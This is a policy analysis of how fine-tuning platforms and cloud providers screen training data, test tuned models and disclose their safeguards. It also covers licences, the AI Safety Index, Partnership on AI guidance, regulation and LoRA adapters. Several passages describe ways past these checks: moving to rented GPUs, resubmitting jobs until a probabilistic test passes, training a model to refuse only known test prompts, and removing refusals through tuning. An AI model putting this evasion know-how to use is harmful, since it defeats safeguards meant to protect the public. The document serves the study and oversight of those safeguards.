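Meta's licence for Llama 4, dated April 2025, is closer to the Inkling policy. It includes a separate acceptable use policy, which also has a long list of prohibited uses. Anyone who distributes the model or a tuned version must include a copy of the licence, so Meta's rules also apply to people who got the weights from someone else. The Apache License 2.0 is a permissive licence originally written for software, and it has no use policy. People who redistribute a model under it must keep the licence and certain notices with the model. Alibaba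 released Qwen3-8B, the base model in one of Thinking Machines' code examples, under this licence.

| Question | Thinking Machines' model policy | Meta's Llama 4 terms | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it prohibit particular uses? | Yes, in a detailed list | Yes, in a detailed list | No |
| Can a customer remove safety measures? | Not for a prohibited purpose; possibly not at all | Not intentionally | Yes |
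| Do the rules on use cover a tuned version? | Yes | Yes | There are none |
| What about other people who use the model? | The customer is responsible for users of its product | The licence must accompany the weights | Licence and notices must accompany the weights |

Thinking Machines' policy is unclear about whether users may remove safety measures. One long sentence forbids users to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures" in the model, then ends by referring to conduct and content that the policy prohibits. This could ban all removal of the measures, or only removal done in order to break another rule. Under the broad reading, a researcher who fine-tuned Inkling to remove its refusals would be in breach, even if the purpose was to study the effect. The company seems unlikely to want this, since it encourages safety researchers to study the risks of fine-tuning on Tinker.

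Other rules in the policy would be difficult to enforce through any check on a tuning job. Thinking Machines prohibits using its models to make automated decisions that affect people's rights, including decisions about jobs and housing. An employer might tune Inkling on job applications and past hiring decisions. The file would contain nothing that a harmful-content screen should flag, and the tuned model could refuse every dangerous request in a safety test. Whether the employer broke the rule would depend on whether a person made the final decision, and Thinking Machines could not learn that from the training data or the model's answers. The policy gives an email address for reporting incidents, and such reports may be the only way the company learns of breaches like this one.

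## How Amazon, Microsoft and Google treat closed and open models on one cloud

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest general cloud companies (or hyperscalers), sell fine-tuning of both closed and open-weight models, so one customer can tune GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model from the same account. If a hyperscaler checks the GPT-4.1 job more closely, the reason probably has to do with the models, since the company's staff, machines and general terms are the same for both jobs.

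How much a hyperscaler can check also depends on which of its products the customer uses. In managed tuning, the customer uploads a file of examples and the company runs the training. Microsoft sells this on Foundry, Amazon on Bedrock and Google on Vertex AI. Managed machine-learning infrastructure, such as Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning or Amazon's SageMaker, gives the customer more control over the training code while the company sets up the machines. A customer can also rent GPUs, the processors that run most language models, and install everything else.

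### Microsoft's checks on OpenAI models

Microsoft sells OpenAI's closed models on its cloud, Azure, and checks customers' fine-tuning jobs itself. As of November 2025, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one check before training and another after.

Before training, Microsoft checks the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails. The customer gets a message that the data "failed RAI checks" (responsible AI), followed by the types of harm, such as "hate_fairness" or "violence".

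After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often it produces harmful content of the same four types. If the rate is too high for any type, the customer can't deploy the model and gets a second message naming the types where the rate was too high. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check. It keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable, and doesn't store the training data for the evaluation.

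The guide doesn't give the severity level at which a training file fails. Microsoft's content filter, which checks prompts and answers once a model is in use, rates content as safe, low, medium or high. By default it blocks medium and high, according to Microsoft's configuration instructions. The check on training data may use the same cut-off, but Microsoft doesn't confirm this.

The test of the tuned model uses what Microsoft calls its built-in risk and safety metrics. Customers can run similar tests on their own applications, and Microsoft explains how that version works. One GPT-4o model writes hostile prompts, and another rates the severity of each answer. The defect rate for a type of harm *c* is the share of answers whose severity passes a threshold:

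$$D_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s_{c,i} > \tau_c\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *s* is the severity of each answer, and τ is the threshold. The bracket equals one when an answer's severity passes the threshold and zero otherwise. A model with six such answers out of 200 would have a defect rate of 3%. If the test before deployment works the same way, Microsoft must have chosen both a severity threshold and a maximum defect rate. The guide gives neither, so a customer can't reproduce the test.

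None of Microsoft's four types of harm obviously covers fraud or malware, though its definition of violence includes descriptions of weapons. A model tuned to write convincing phishing emails could therefore pass Microsoft's test if the emails contained none of the four harms. OpenAI's evaluation has 13 categories, including advice on illicit acts. The customer version of Microsoft's hate measurement covers some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity or nationality, but none defined by religion, disability or sexuality. Microsoft recommends that version mainly for English text.

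Microsoft also compared the automated ratings with those of human reviewers, using 500 short English texts for each type of harm. The two sets of ratings were usually close on self-harm and sexual content but agreed less often on violence and hate. Microsoft attributes this partly to differences between the instructions it gave the reviewers and those it gave the model.

Customers have had much the same problems with Microsoft's data check as with OpenAI's. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) described removing every example that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged, but still failing Microsoft's check for violence. The data included scenes from films and television. Cohen complained that Microsoft didn't identify the offending rows. The error message that Ayala (2025) posted a few months later, in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model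 in Azure AI*, included what looks like a count of 70 violent lines and a place for sample line numbers. Microsoft may have made its message more specific by then, whereas OpenAI seems to have made its own vaguer.

Ayala's organisation needed the violent examples to build a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filter on deployed models, but the tuning job still failed. This is consistent with Microsoft's guide, which states that customers can't change the thresholds for tuning and that a custom filter doesn't affect them. Ayala asked for a way around the check and got no public reply. Microsoft apparently had no exception for training equivalent to the one it granted for deployed models.

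A customer can't avoid the second check by stopping a job early. As of May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, pausing a job on an OpenAI model creates a usable checkpoint only after safety evaluations finish, but Tinker customers can query a partly trained model at any time. Foundry also separates the permission to train a model from the permission to deploy it. An employee who can only train would need a colleague's help to deploy a harmful model, though this separation offers no protection when the whole organisation intends misuse.

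Microsoft will keep tuned versions of gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini working on Foundry until 31 March 2027, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). OpenAI plans to shut down its own tuned versions earlier, on 14 January.

Microsoft also lets customers tune a newer model than any they can tune on OpenAI's self-serve platform. In May 2026, it announced "gated" general availability of reinforcement tuning for GPT-5, which suggests that customers need approval. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, four months after the newest models available for self-serve tuning at OpenAI. Approved customers therefore start from a more capable model and could do somewhat more harm if the checks failed.

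### Open models on Foundry

In December 2025, Microsoft added four open-weight models to managed fine-tuning on Foundry. AliciaFrame (2025) announced Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3B in *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, with Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a week later. The announcement promised "the same experience, regardless of model choice" and covered prices and the user interface, but didn't mention safety checks.

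Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear whether the two checks apply to these models. The November 2025 guide to safety evaluation lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, but it predates the announcement. The May 2026 tuning guide lists all four open models as public previews. It mentions safety evaluation only when explaining how to pause a job, and pausing works only for OpenAI's closed models.

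The guide doesn't mention testing tuned Qwen models, but this is poor evidence of whether Microsoft tests tuned open models, because the guide also leaves out the harm check on training data for GPT-4.1. The only automatic file checks it describes are for format, text encoding and size. A customer whose harmless data had failed the harm check for GPT-4.1 could find out more by submitting the same file for Qwen.

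Microsoft is clearer about models already in use. It applies its content filter by default to models on serverless deployments, where customers pay for use without managing machines. For text, the default filter blocks content of medium severity or above, as it does for OpenAI models. No filter is available for some types of model.

This kind of filter is a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs. Tuning can remove the model's refusals without changing the filter, so the filter might still block a violent answer that the original model would have refused to write. But like the tuning checks, it looks mainly for four types of harm, and it works only while Microsoft handles the traffic.

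Microsoft's other safeguards can cover open-weight models. Microsoft includes gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, among the OpenAI models that come with its guardrails and abuse detection. For these safeguards, Microsoft seems to group models by their developer or by how it sells them. A customer would have to look up the particular model and type of deployment to know which safeguards apply.

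### Claude and open models on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, reported that Anthropic offered fine-tuning of this "older and smaller" model through Bedrock, with safety mitigations in place. The institute cited a 2024 AWS blog post but didn't explain what the mitigations were or how well they worked.

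Anthropic's choice of Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning may itself limit misuse. A customer who managed to remove its refusals would still have a much weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's main model at the time in the institute's comparison. Many open-weight models available by then were also stronger than Claude 3 Haiku.

AWS says little about checking tuning jobs, but it appears to test at least some tuned models and fail those that break the model developer's rules. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of June 2026, customers may have to pay for a failed job if "automated tests" find that the model's responses conflict with its developer's licence terms and policies. AWS doesn't list the models or describe the tests. Microsoft, by comparison, bears the cost of a job that fails its checks.

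If AWS tests answers against each developer's rules, the same dataset could fail with Llama 4 and pass with a Qwen model whose licence sets no limits on use. AWS could still apply its own acceptable use policy, which covers every model on Bedrock.

Permitted uses also vary by developer. AWS advises public-sector customers to check a model's terms before any engineering work, because developers may restrict uses such as predictive policing, facial recognition and automated decisions about people. Some restrictions are absolute, while others allow exceptions with the developer's approval.

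### What Bedrock does by default

AWS runs abuse detection on Bedrock without any setup by the customer. Classifiers look for harmful content in prompts and answers, estimate the type of harm, and assign a confidence level. According to the June document, AWS "may" run them on its own and other developers' models, and this "may include" models tuned on Bedrock, so AWS doesn't commit to checking every tuned model.

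The system also checks for repeated behaviour. AWS can compile the classifiers' results and share them with the model's developer, though under the June document it could not share the prompts or answers. Anthropic might therefore learn, without seeing the conversations, that a customer's use of Claude had triggered many warnings.

When AWS detects a possible breach of its rules, it can email the customer to ask about their use of Bedrock, and it may suspend access if the customer doesn't reply or won't comply. This is much slower than Microsoft's content filter, which stops an answer before the user sees it. AWS's abuse-detection document describes immediate blocking only for apparent child sexual abuse material in images.

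Customers who want Bedrock to block other harmful prompts or answers generally have to add a filter themselves, for example with Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's security advice treats such filters as an addition to the models' built-in safety mechanisms, which are the part that fine-tuning is most likely to weaken. Tuning a model therefore gives customers more reason to add a filter, but those with bad intentions can leave it out.

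By November 2026, AWS had introduced different data retention and review rules for different models, at least in the European Sovereign Cloud edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps traffic flagged by its classifiers for up to 30 days so that automated systems can check it for abuse. The open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review flagged traffic. Some customers can get an exemption from data retention.

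This is the clearest case of a hyperscaler monitoring open and closed models differently. OpenAI made both gpt-oss and the closed models, and AWS runs both on the same service, but the retention rule applies only to the closed ones. AWS doesn't explain the difference. Capability may be part of the reason, since the strictest rule covers two of Anthropic's more recent models. Retaining traffic also does less to limit misuse of a model that customers can download and run elsewhere.

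The November edition omits the June document's sentences about running classifiers on tuned models and billing for failed jobs. These omissions don't prove that AWS has stopped either check, because the new document is for a separate European region and AWS rewrote most of the page. But customers in that region have less information about tuned models than the June document gave.

In September 2025, AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* stated that customers had to buy Provisioned Throughput (reserved capacity) to use a customised model. The price can deter some casual users, though AWS doesn't present it as a safeguard. The document also described how to import models that customers had tuned elsewhere, so Bedrock can serve a model whose training AWS never saw.

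### SageMaker and Amazon's own models

On SageMaker, customers work at a lower level than on Bedrock and can bring more of their own training code. Amazon still runs automated abuse detection there when customers deploy Nova Forge models, which are customised versions of its own Nova models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers for harmful content like those on Bedrock, with no human review.

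AWS doesn't appear to publish a similar promise for open-weight models that customers tune on SageMaker. If it has none, two customers on the same SageMaker machines could get different monitoring because one chose Nova and the other Llama. The Nova case shows that monitoring can work on managed infrastructure, so any gap for open models would reflect AWS's decision about where to use it, perhaps because customers choose SageMaker for privacy and control.

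### Gemini on Google Cloud

Google has let customers tune much stronger closed models than Anthropic has. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed five Gemini models available for supervised tuning on Vertex AI, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which represented Google in the institute's comparison of leading companies. If a harmful tuning job on Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone undetected, the resulting model could have been far more capable than one tuned from Claude 3 Haiku.

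The institute reported that Google also had safety mitigations in place, citing Google's documentation of safety settings for the Gemini API. Such settings control what a model may return to a user, so the citation offers little support for any claim about screening training files or testing tuned models. Google may well do both, but the institute's report doesn't establish it.

Google also publishes Gemma, a family of open-weight models. The institute noted that Gemma had no tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive later changes to the weights. Google could still check fine-tuning jobs on its own cloud for Gemma or another developer's open model. It is unclear whether it does, or whether any checks differ from those for Gemini.

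### From managed tuning to rented GPUs

Microsoft's cloud offers more than one way to fine-tune OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. By September 2025, Microsoft (2025) was offering a notebook, a document containing code that customers can run, for tuning the model on Azure Machine Learning. The notebook covered setting up the machines, configuring and training an adapter, and deploying the result. Microsoft added the model to Foundry's managed tuning about three months later.

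The same split exists for Meta's models. Microsoft offered fine-tuning of Llama 4 Scout on "managed compute", where customers use their own GPU allowance and can adjust more training settings. It places the weights of models deployed this way on dedicated virtual machines. Microsoft describes its default content filter as a feature of serverless deployments, so customers on managed compute may not have one.

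Customers who rent a GPU don't need to use a notebook. They can log in to a virtual machine, download an open-weight model and train it with any software they like. The cloud company can still enforce its general terms, but customers never give it a training file to screen or a finished model to test.

| Product and model | Check of training data | Test before deployment | Default check on prompts and answers |
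|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI closed models | Yes, for four types of harm | Yes, can block deployment | Filter and abuse detection |
| Microsoft Foundry, the four open models | Unclear | Unclear | Filter on most serverless deployments |
| Azure managed compute, open models | None found | None found | None found |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude 3 Haiku | Unclear | Probably, against Anthropic's terms | Abuse detection may run |
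| Amazon Bedrock, open models | None found | Possibly, against the developer's terms | Abuse detection may run |
| Amazon SageMaker, Nova Forge models | None found | None found | Abuse detection |
| Amazon SageMaker, open models | None found | None found | None found |
| Google Vertex AI, Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | Safety settings; details for tuned models unclear |
| Google Cloud, open models | Not established | Not established | Not established |
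| Rented GPUs on any of the three | None built into the product | None built into the product | None built into the product |

If Microsoft rejected a training file for gpt-oss-20b on Foundry, the customer could try the notebook on Azure Machine Learning or rent a GPU, possibly also on Azure. A strict check in managed fine-tuning therefore achieves little for an open model unless the cloud provider also acts on the account.

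It may still stop people who lack the skill to run the training themselves, and it warns honest customers about problems in their data. A rejected job could also prompt a cloud provider to check what the same customer does next on its other products. None of the three publicly describes doing this, and it would conflict with some of their privacy promises to business customers.

### When a specialist sells through a cloud

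The hyperscalers' managed services generally run more checks by default than the specialist platforms, which rely mainly on their terms of use. Microsoft filters most serverless models, and AWS at least reserves the right to run classifiers on tuned ones. The difference is smaller before deployment, because neither Microsoft nor Amazon clearly promises to screen training data for open models, and Amazon only hints that it tests the tuned model.

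Fireworks AI has also sold its service through Microsoft Foundry since March 2026. Customers choose a model from Foundry's catalogue and manage it from their Azure account, but the model runs on Fireworks' cloud. This is an exception to Microsoft's earlier account of how it protects data, in which it described its AI platforms as "100% hosted by Microsoft on its own servers", with no live connection to model providers.

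Customers can also bring their own models. Fireworks AI invites them to train on its platform and deploy on Foundry, or to use weights they trained anywhere else. As of April 2026, the process went as follows, according to Microsoft's setup guide:

1. An administrator turns on the preview feature for the organisation's Azure subscription.
2. The customer uploads the full weights of a model with a supported design, such as DeepSeek or Kimi. Foundry doesn't accept adapters by this route.
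3. The customer registers the model and deploys it. Microsoft applies its default guardrail unless the customer specifies a different one.

The customer gains a filter that Fireworks AI doesn't publicly say it offers by default on its own platform. But Microsoft doesn't put the tuned model through the test it requires for GPT-4.1. It states that it doesn't evaluate the safety of models deployed through Fireworks, and makes customers "solely responsible" for doing so. A model tuned at Fireworks to comply with every request could therefore be deployed on Foundry with the filter as its only safeguard. The filter might stop violent or sexual answers, but phishing emails would be harder to catch because a good one looks like ordinary business correspondence.

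Microsoft has since added a "direct passthrough", which sends requests to Fireworks' own interface through an Azure address. In Microsoft's example, which uses a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Fireworks manages the session. It is unclear whether Microsoft's guardrail still checks requests sent this way.

The arrangement also divides the evidence of misuse between two companies. Microsoft has the customer's account and deployment settings, while Fireworks runs the model. On its own platform, Fireworks doesn't store prompts or answers for open models by default. Microsoft warns customers that the two companies share data and that different data-handling rules apply. Either company could probably shut down a harmful deployment, but Microsoft's setup guide doesn't mention whether either looks for one.

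## What platforms and vendors publish about their safeguards

OpenAI and Microsoft tell a customer whose fine-tuning job fails a check which type of harm caused the failure. Journalists, regulators and businesses comparing providers have only the public documents, which show that some companies run checks but contain very little about how well the checks work.

### The disclosure grid

The Microsoft column below covers OpenAI's closed models on Foundry, the Amazon column Bedrock, and the Google column Gemini. Dates are those of the company documents. "Not found" means the company's tuning guides, product pages or terms don't give the information. "Not checked" means the question is still open, because the company may publish the information somewhere else.

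| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | Together AI | Fireworks | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of data screening | Yes (Aug 2023) | Yes (Nov 2025) | Unclear (June 2026) | Unclear | Not found (May 2026) | Not found | Not found (Jan 2026) |
| Harm categories | 13, for the tuned model (Aug 2026) | Four (Nov 2025) | Refers to each developer's rules (June 2026) | Not checked | General bans only (May 2026) | General bans only (Apr 2026) | General bans (Jan 2026); detailed list for its own models (July 2026) |
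| Pass thresholds | Exist, no figures (Aug 2026) | Exist, no figures (Nov 2025) | Not found (June 2026) | Not checked | No test found | No test found | No test found |
| Error rates | Not found in tuning guide (Aug 2026) | Only for a related tool (undated) | Not checked | Not checked | No test found | No test found | No test found |
| Retention of training data | Until the customer deletes it (Nov 2026) | Customer can delete it at any time (Nov 2024) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Uploaded files kept until the customer deletes them (undated) | About 30 days after an ordinary termination, not guaranteed (Jan 2026) |
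| Jobs or accounts blocked | Not found in tuning guide (Aug 2026) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Incident reports | Regular reports on misuse (July 2026) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

OpenAI and Microsoft disclose the most, and outsiders can already use what they publish to criticize their safeguards. For example, Microsoft lists four types of harm, and fraud isn't obviously among them. Outsiders can't do the same with Together AI's terms, because they ban certain uses without describing a test.

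### What the missing numbers hide

OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model if "too many" examples fail in a category, and Microsoft blocks one that produces harmful content above "an acceptable rate". Either phrase could mean a limit of one harmful answer in a thousand or one in five.

Even an exact threshold would mean little without the number of test examples. Suppose a tuned model gives harmful answers to a fraction *p* of the prompts in some category, and the company tests it on *n* prompts and accepts a failure rate of up to *t*. If each answer is independent, the chance that the model passes is

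$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor tn \rfloor} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where *k* is the number of harmful answers. Take a model that fails 10% of the time and a threshold of 5%. With 20 prompts, the model passes if it gives no more than one harmful answer, which happens about 39% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, it has less than a one in a million chance of passing. If the company used a fresh set of 20 prompts for each attempt, a customer who submitted the model three times would have better than a three in four chance of getting it through.

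The same arithmetic could explain some of the complaints on OpenAI's forum. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer repeated a job that had passed, and it failed. This could happen by chance if the model was close to the threshold, or because OpenAI had tightened the threshold or changed the prompts. The developer asked whether OpenAI had changed something but had no published figure to check.

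Error rates would show how often a check blocks harmless jobs and how often it misses harmful ones. Microsoft's comparison of automated and human ratings for a related tool provides similar information, but it covers single answers and doesn't show how many harmless models Microsoft blocks.

A count of blocked jobs could mislead readers if the company doesn't also publish error rates. Suppose a company screens 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious, and its check catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 1,089 jobs, of which only 90, about 8%, would be malicious and 999 would be legitimate.

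Retention rules determine whether a company can reconstruct a fine-tuning job after a complaint. As of November 2026, OpenAI keeps fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and customers can set a file to expire automatically. It also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the logs for a fine-tuning job include the training examples, so an outsider can't tell what would remain after a customer deleted the file.

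Some OpenAI customers can get approval for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of the logs. For ordinary requests to many models, it also stops OpenAI from storing data to run the service, but this doesn't apply to tuning jobs or files. An approved customer might therefore leave a training file on OpenAI's servers but few records of how they used the tuned model. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* stated, as of November 2024, that customers could delete their training data at any time.

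Incident reports could show whether people misuse fine-tuned models in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits OpenAI with regularly reporting malicious uses it has disrupted. Such reports would help outsiders judge the fine-tuning checks only if they separated fine-tuned models from ordinary ones. Outsiders would also want to know whether a harmful fine-tuned model had passed the checks, since that would show the checks had failed.

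### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The Future of Life Institute grades leading AI companies twice a year. One of its indicators, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", separates fine-tuning on a company's own platform, "where core safety filters remain active", from full releases of weights, which users can modify as they like. If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or releasing its frontier models, the institute assumes that the public can neither fine-tune them nor get their weights.

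The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gives the fine-tuning indicator no separate score. The indicator belongs to a group called "Current Harms", which had seven indicators in the Winter 2025 edition and has nine in the July 2026 edition. The institute compiles evidence on each company, and independent experts review it. Each expert gives one letter grade for the whole group and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much fine-tuning counted.

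Whether a company releases its model weights may have little effect on its Current Harms grade. In July 2026, Z.ai received a C- even though it had released the full weights of its frontier model without tamper-resistant safeguards. Meta, which had kept its frontier model's weights private, received a D-.

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier weights private; Claude 3 Haiku tunable, with mitigations | Same |
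| OpenAI | Frontier weights private; three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini tunable; gpt-oss open, no tamper-resistant safeguards | Tuning service closing; gpt-oss open, tamper resistance not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier weights private; five Gemini models tunable, with mitigations; Gemma open, no tamper-resistant safeguards | Four Gemini models tunable, with mitigations; Gemma open, tamper resistance not mentioned |
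| Meta | Frontier weights open, no tamper-resistant safeguards | Frontier weights private; older Llama models open, no tamper-resistant safeguards |
| xAI | Frontier weights private; Grok 1 open, no tamper-resistant safeguards | Same |
| DeepSeek | Frontier weights open, no tamper-resistant safeguards | Same |
| Z.ai | Frontier weights open, no tamper-resistant safeguards | Same |
| Alibaba Cloud | Frontier weights private; other Qwen models open, no tamper-resistant safeguards | Same |
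| Mistral | Not covered | Frontier weights open, no tamper-resistant safeguards |

Meta's entry changed the most, because the institute now counts Muse Spark, Meta's newest model, as frontier instead of Llama 4 Maverick. The Llama weights already in circulation are no safer than before. In the July edition, the institute also no longer says that gpt-oss and Gemma lack tamper-resistant safeguards. This is probably an editing change, since the institute gives no evidence that either family has gained such safeguards.

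The index's entries on tuning services give little detail. The Future of Life Institute still doesn't describe the mitigations it credits to Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini, though for Gemini the July edition cites Google's tuning instructions instead of general safety settings. OpenAI's entry mentions no mitigations, but it lists the models customers can tune and links to the same OpenAI guide that sets out the 13 categories and the blocking rule. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI does less than Anthropic or Google, although OpenAI has published far more about its checks.

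The institute also relies on the doubtful assumption that tuning on a company's platform "preserves core safety guardrails". That may be true of a separate filter that checks the model's answers, but Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own service. A better indicator would cover what the company tests after tuning and what happens to a model that fails.

Both editions of the best-known public scorecard cover only developers, so they don't help someone compare hosts. The institute selects companies mainly for having the most capable models. Microsoft, Together AI, Fireworks AI and Thinking Machines have no entries, and Amazon appears only as the service through which customers tune Claude. Alibaba Cloud is both a developer and a cloud company, but its entry covers only the release of Qwen's weights.

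The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell the public and has difficulty distinguishing a company with weak safeguards from one that doesn't describe them. Both problems also apply to the disclosure grid.

### The Partnership on AI's guidance for hosts

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, made an early attempt to set out what hosts should do. In April 2024, it held a workshop with GitHub on the risks of open models. The resulting paper, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, divides the work of preventing misuse among developers, "model adapters", "model hosting services" and the makers of applications.

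A tuning platform fits two of these roles. The accompanying checklist, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, defines hosting services as companies that make models available to others, such as GitHub, Civitai and Hugging Face. Its model adapters include companies that fine-tune models and companies that provide services to support fine-tuning, such as Databricks. Together AI fills both roles when it tunes a model and then serves it.

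The Partnership on AI's guidance is firmest about monitoring. It says that hosts that run models for users should monitor use directly and enforce their terms, because they can see how the models are used. Penalties could range from a warning to suspension and, in severe cases, a report to the authorities. Hosts can't monitor downloaded models, so the guidance suggests that they follow up reports of abuse and make harmful models harder to find. It also recommends that hosts give outsiders a secure way to report incidents and decide in advance when they would stop hosting a model.

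On paper, the specialist platforms meet part of this, since all three can suspend customers and Thinking Machines takes incident reports about its own models. They are weaker on monitoring, since Together AI and Thinking Machines reserve the right to monitor but don't promise to.

The guidance is more tentative about disclosure. Hosts "could" regularly publish transparency reports on total usage and the number and nature of violations, while protecting users' privacy. They could also review a model's documentation before hosting it and publish the criteria they used. The Partnership on AI recognises that such reviews would slow down developers who release many versions of a model, and that a host might start to look like a publisher, with a publisher's responsibilities.

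These criteria cover models that users upload. The guidance has no section on screening a tuning dataset or testing the tuned model. Applying the same idea to tuning would mean publishing what the test covers and what counts as a pass. OpenAI has done the first of these. For specialist platforms, the comparable step would be to publish whether they test at all.

### What the law requires

The guidance is voluntary, and the main AI laws do little to require hosts to follow it. Duties to report particular crimes are separate.

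The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some of the documentation duties don't apply to openly licensed models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the authorities.

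A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

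Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Training all of a model's weights takes computing power roughly in proportion to the number of tokens in the training text, so a customer would need about a third as much text as the developer used to reach that threshold. For a recent open-weight model, that means trillions of tokens, whereas a typical tuning file might contain a few million. At this scale neither the customer nor the host becomes a provider, though it could be hard to decide which of them had made the modification, since the customer supplies the data and the host runs the training.

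Even a company that exceeded the threshold would have duties only for its modification. It would have to summarise its training data, but none of the general duties requires it to publish a pass threshold or how many jobs it had blocked. Incident reports on systemic-risk models go to the authorities, so the public might never see them.

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning by the same developer, but a host that only runs small fine-tuning jobs on other companies' models would fall far short of the threshold. The law could cover Thinking Machines if it trained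 a large enough model of its own, but its duties would then concern that model, not its customers' jobs on Qwen.

The Future of Life Institute also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws relevant to the companies it grades. Whether these laws cover hosts depends on how each one defines a developer. Google and OpenAI may have duties under several of these laws because they develop frontier models. Selling a tuning service doesn't bring a company under the European or California rules.

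### Should companies publish their thresholds?

The law largely leaves companies to decide what to publish about their safeguards, so they have to weigh the benefits of openness against the risk of helping people get a harmful model past them.

Publishing thresholds would help honest customers most directly. They could test their models beforehand and learn whether a model had failed narrowly or by a wide margin. Auditors could check whether a vendor applied its own rule, and whether it had relaxed the rule after customers complained or competitors offered looser ones. OpenAI's guide does not state its thresholds, so the company could currently double all of them without revising the guide.

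The objection is that publishing a limit helps an attacker stay just within it. Someone who knew that a model could fail 5% of the tests for illicit advice and still be accepted might tune it to fail 4%, and the model would still give plenty of harmful answers. If the limit were secret, the attacker would have to leave a wider margin or risk a rejection that draws attention to the account.

This objection has some force, but the test prompts are probably a much more valuable secret than the threshold. OpenAI already tells customers which categories failed, so an attacker who can afford several fine-tuning jobs could work out roughly where the limits are. An attacker who knew the test prompts could train the model to refuse them and answer everything else, and the model would pass however strict the threshold was.

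Publishing thresholds alone would also encourage bad comparisons. A vendor that accepts 1% failures on crude, easily refused requests may be less strict than one that accepts 5% on prompts written to get around refusals. Vendors could make the figures usable and still keep the prompts private by publishing the threshold with the number of prompts, a description of their difficulty and the measured error rates. An independent auditor could examine the prompts under a confidentiality agreement.

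Publishing error rates is less risky than publishing thresholds. If a check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless jobs, disclosing that rate would help attackers little and let customers plan for it. The rate of missed attacks is more sensitive because a high figure would reveal a weak check, but it is also the figure a regulator would most want to see. If Together AI or Fireworks AI does screen data, confirming it would give attackers almost no help and might deter a few.

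## Adapters and weights that customers upload or download

Even a host that screened every training file would miss a model trained elsewhere. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Amazon all let customers upload and run finished weights without sharing the training data. Some hosts also let customers download models they tuned on the service, and the host can't see how anyone uses those copies. Many of these files are adapters, which are small enough to transfer easily.

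### How an adapter changes a model

A language model's weights sit mostly in large matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each of these matrices as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

W is a matrix in the base model, and W′ is the tuned model's version of it. B has as many rows as W but only *r* columns. A has *r* rows and as many columns as W. Their product BA is the same size as W, even though A and B are much smaller. The number *r* is called the rank, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only A and B.

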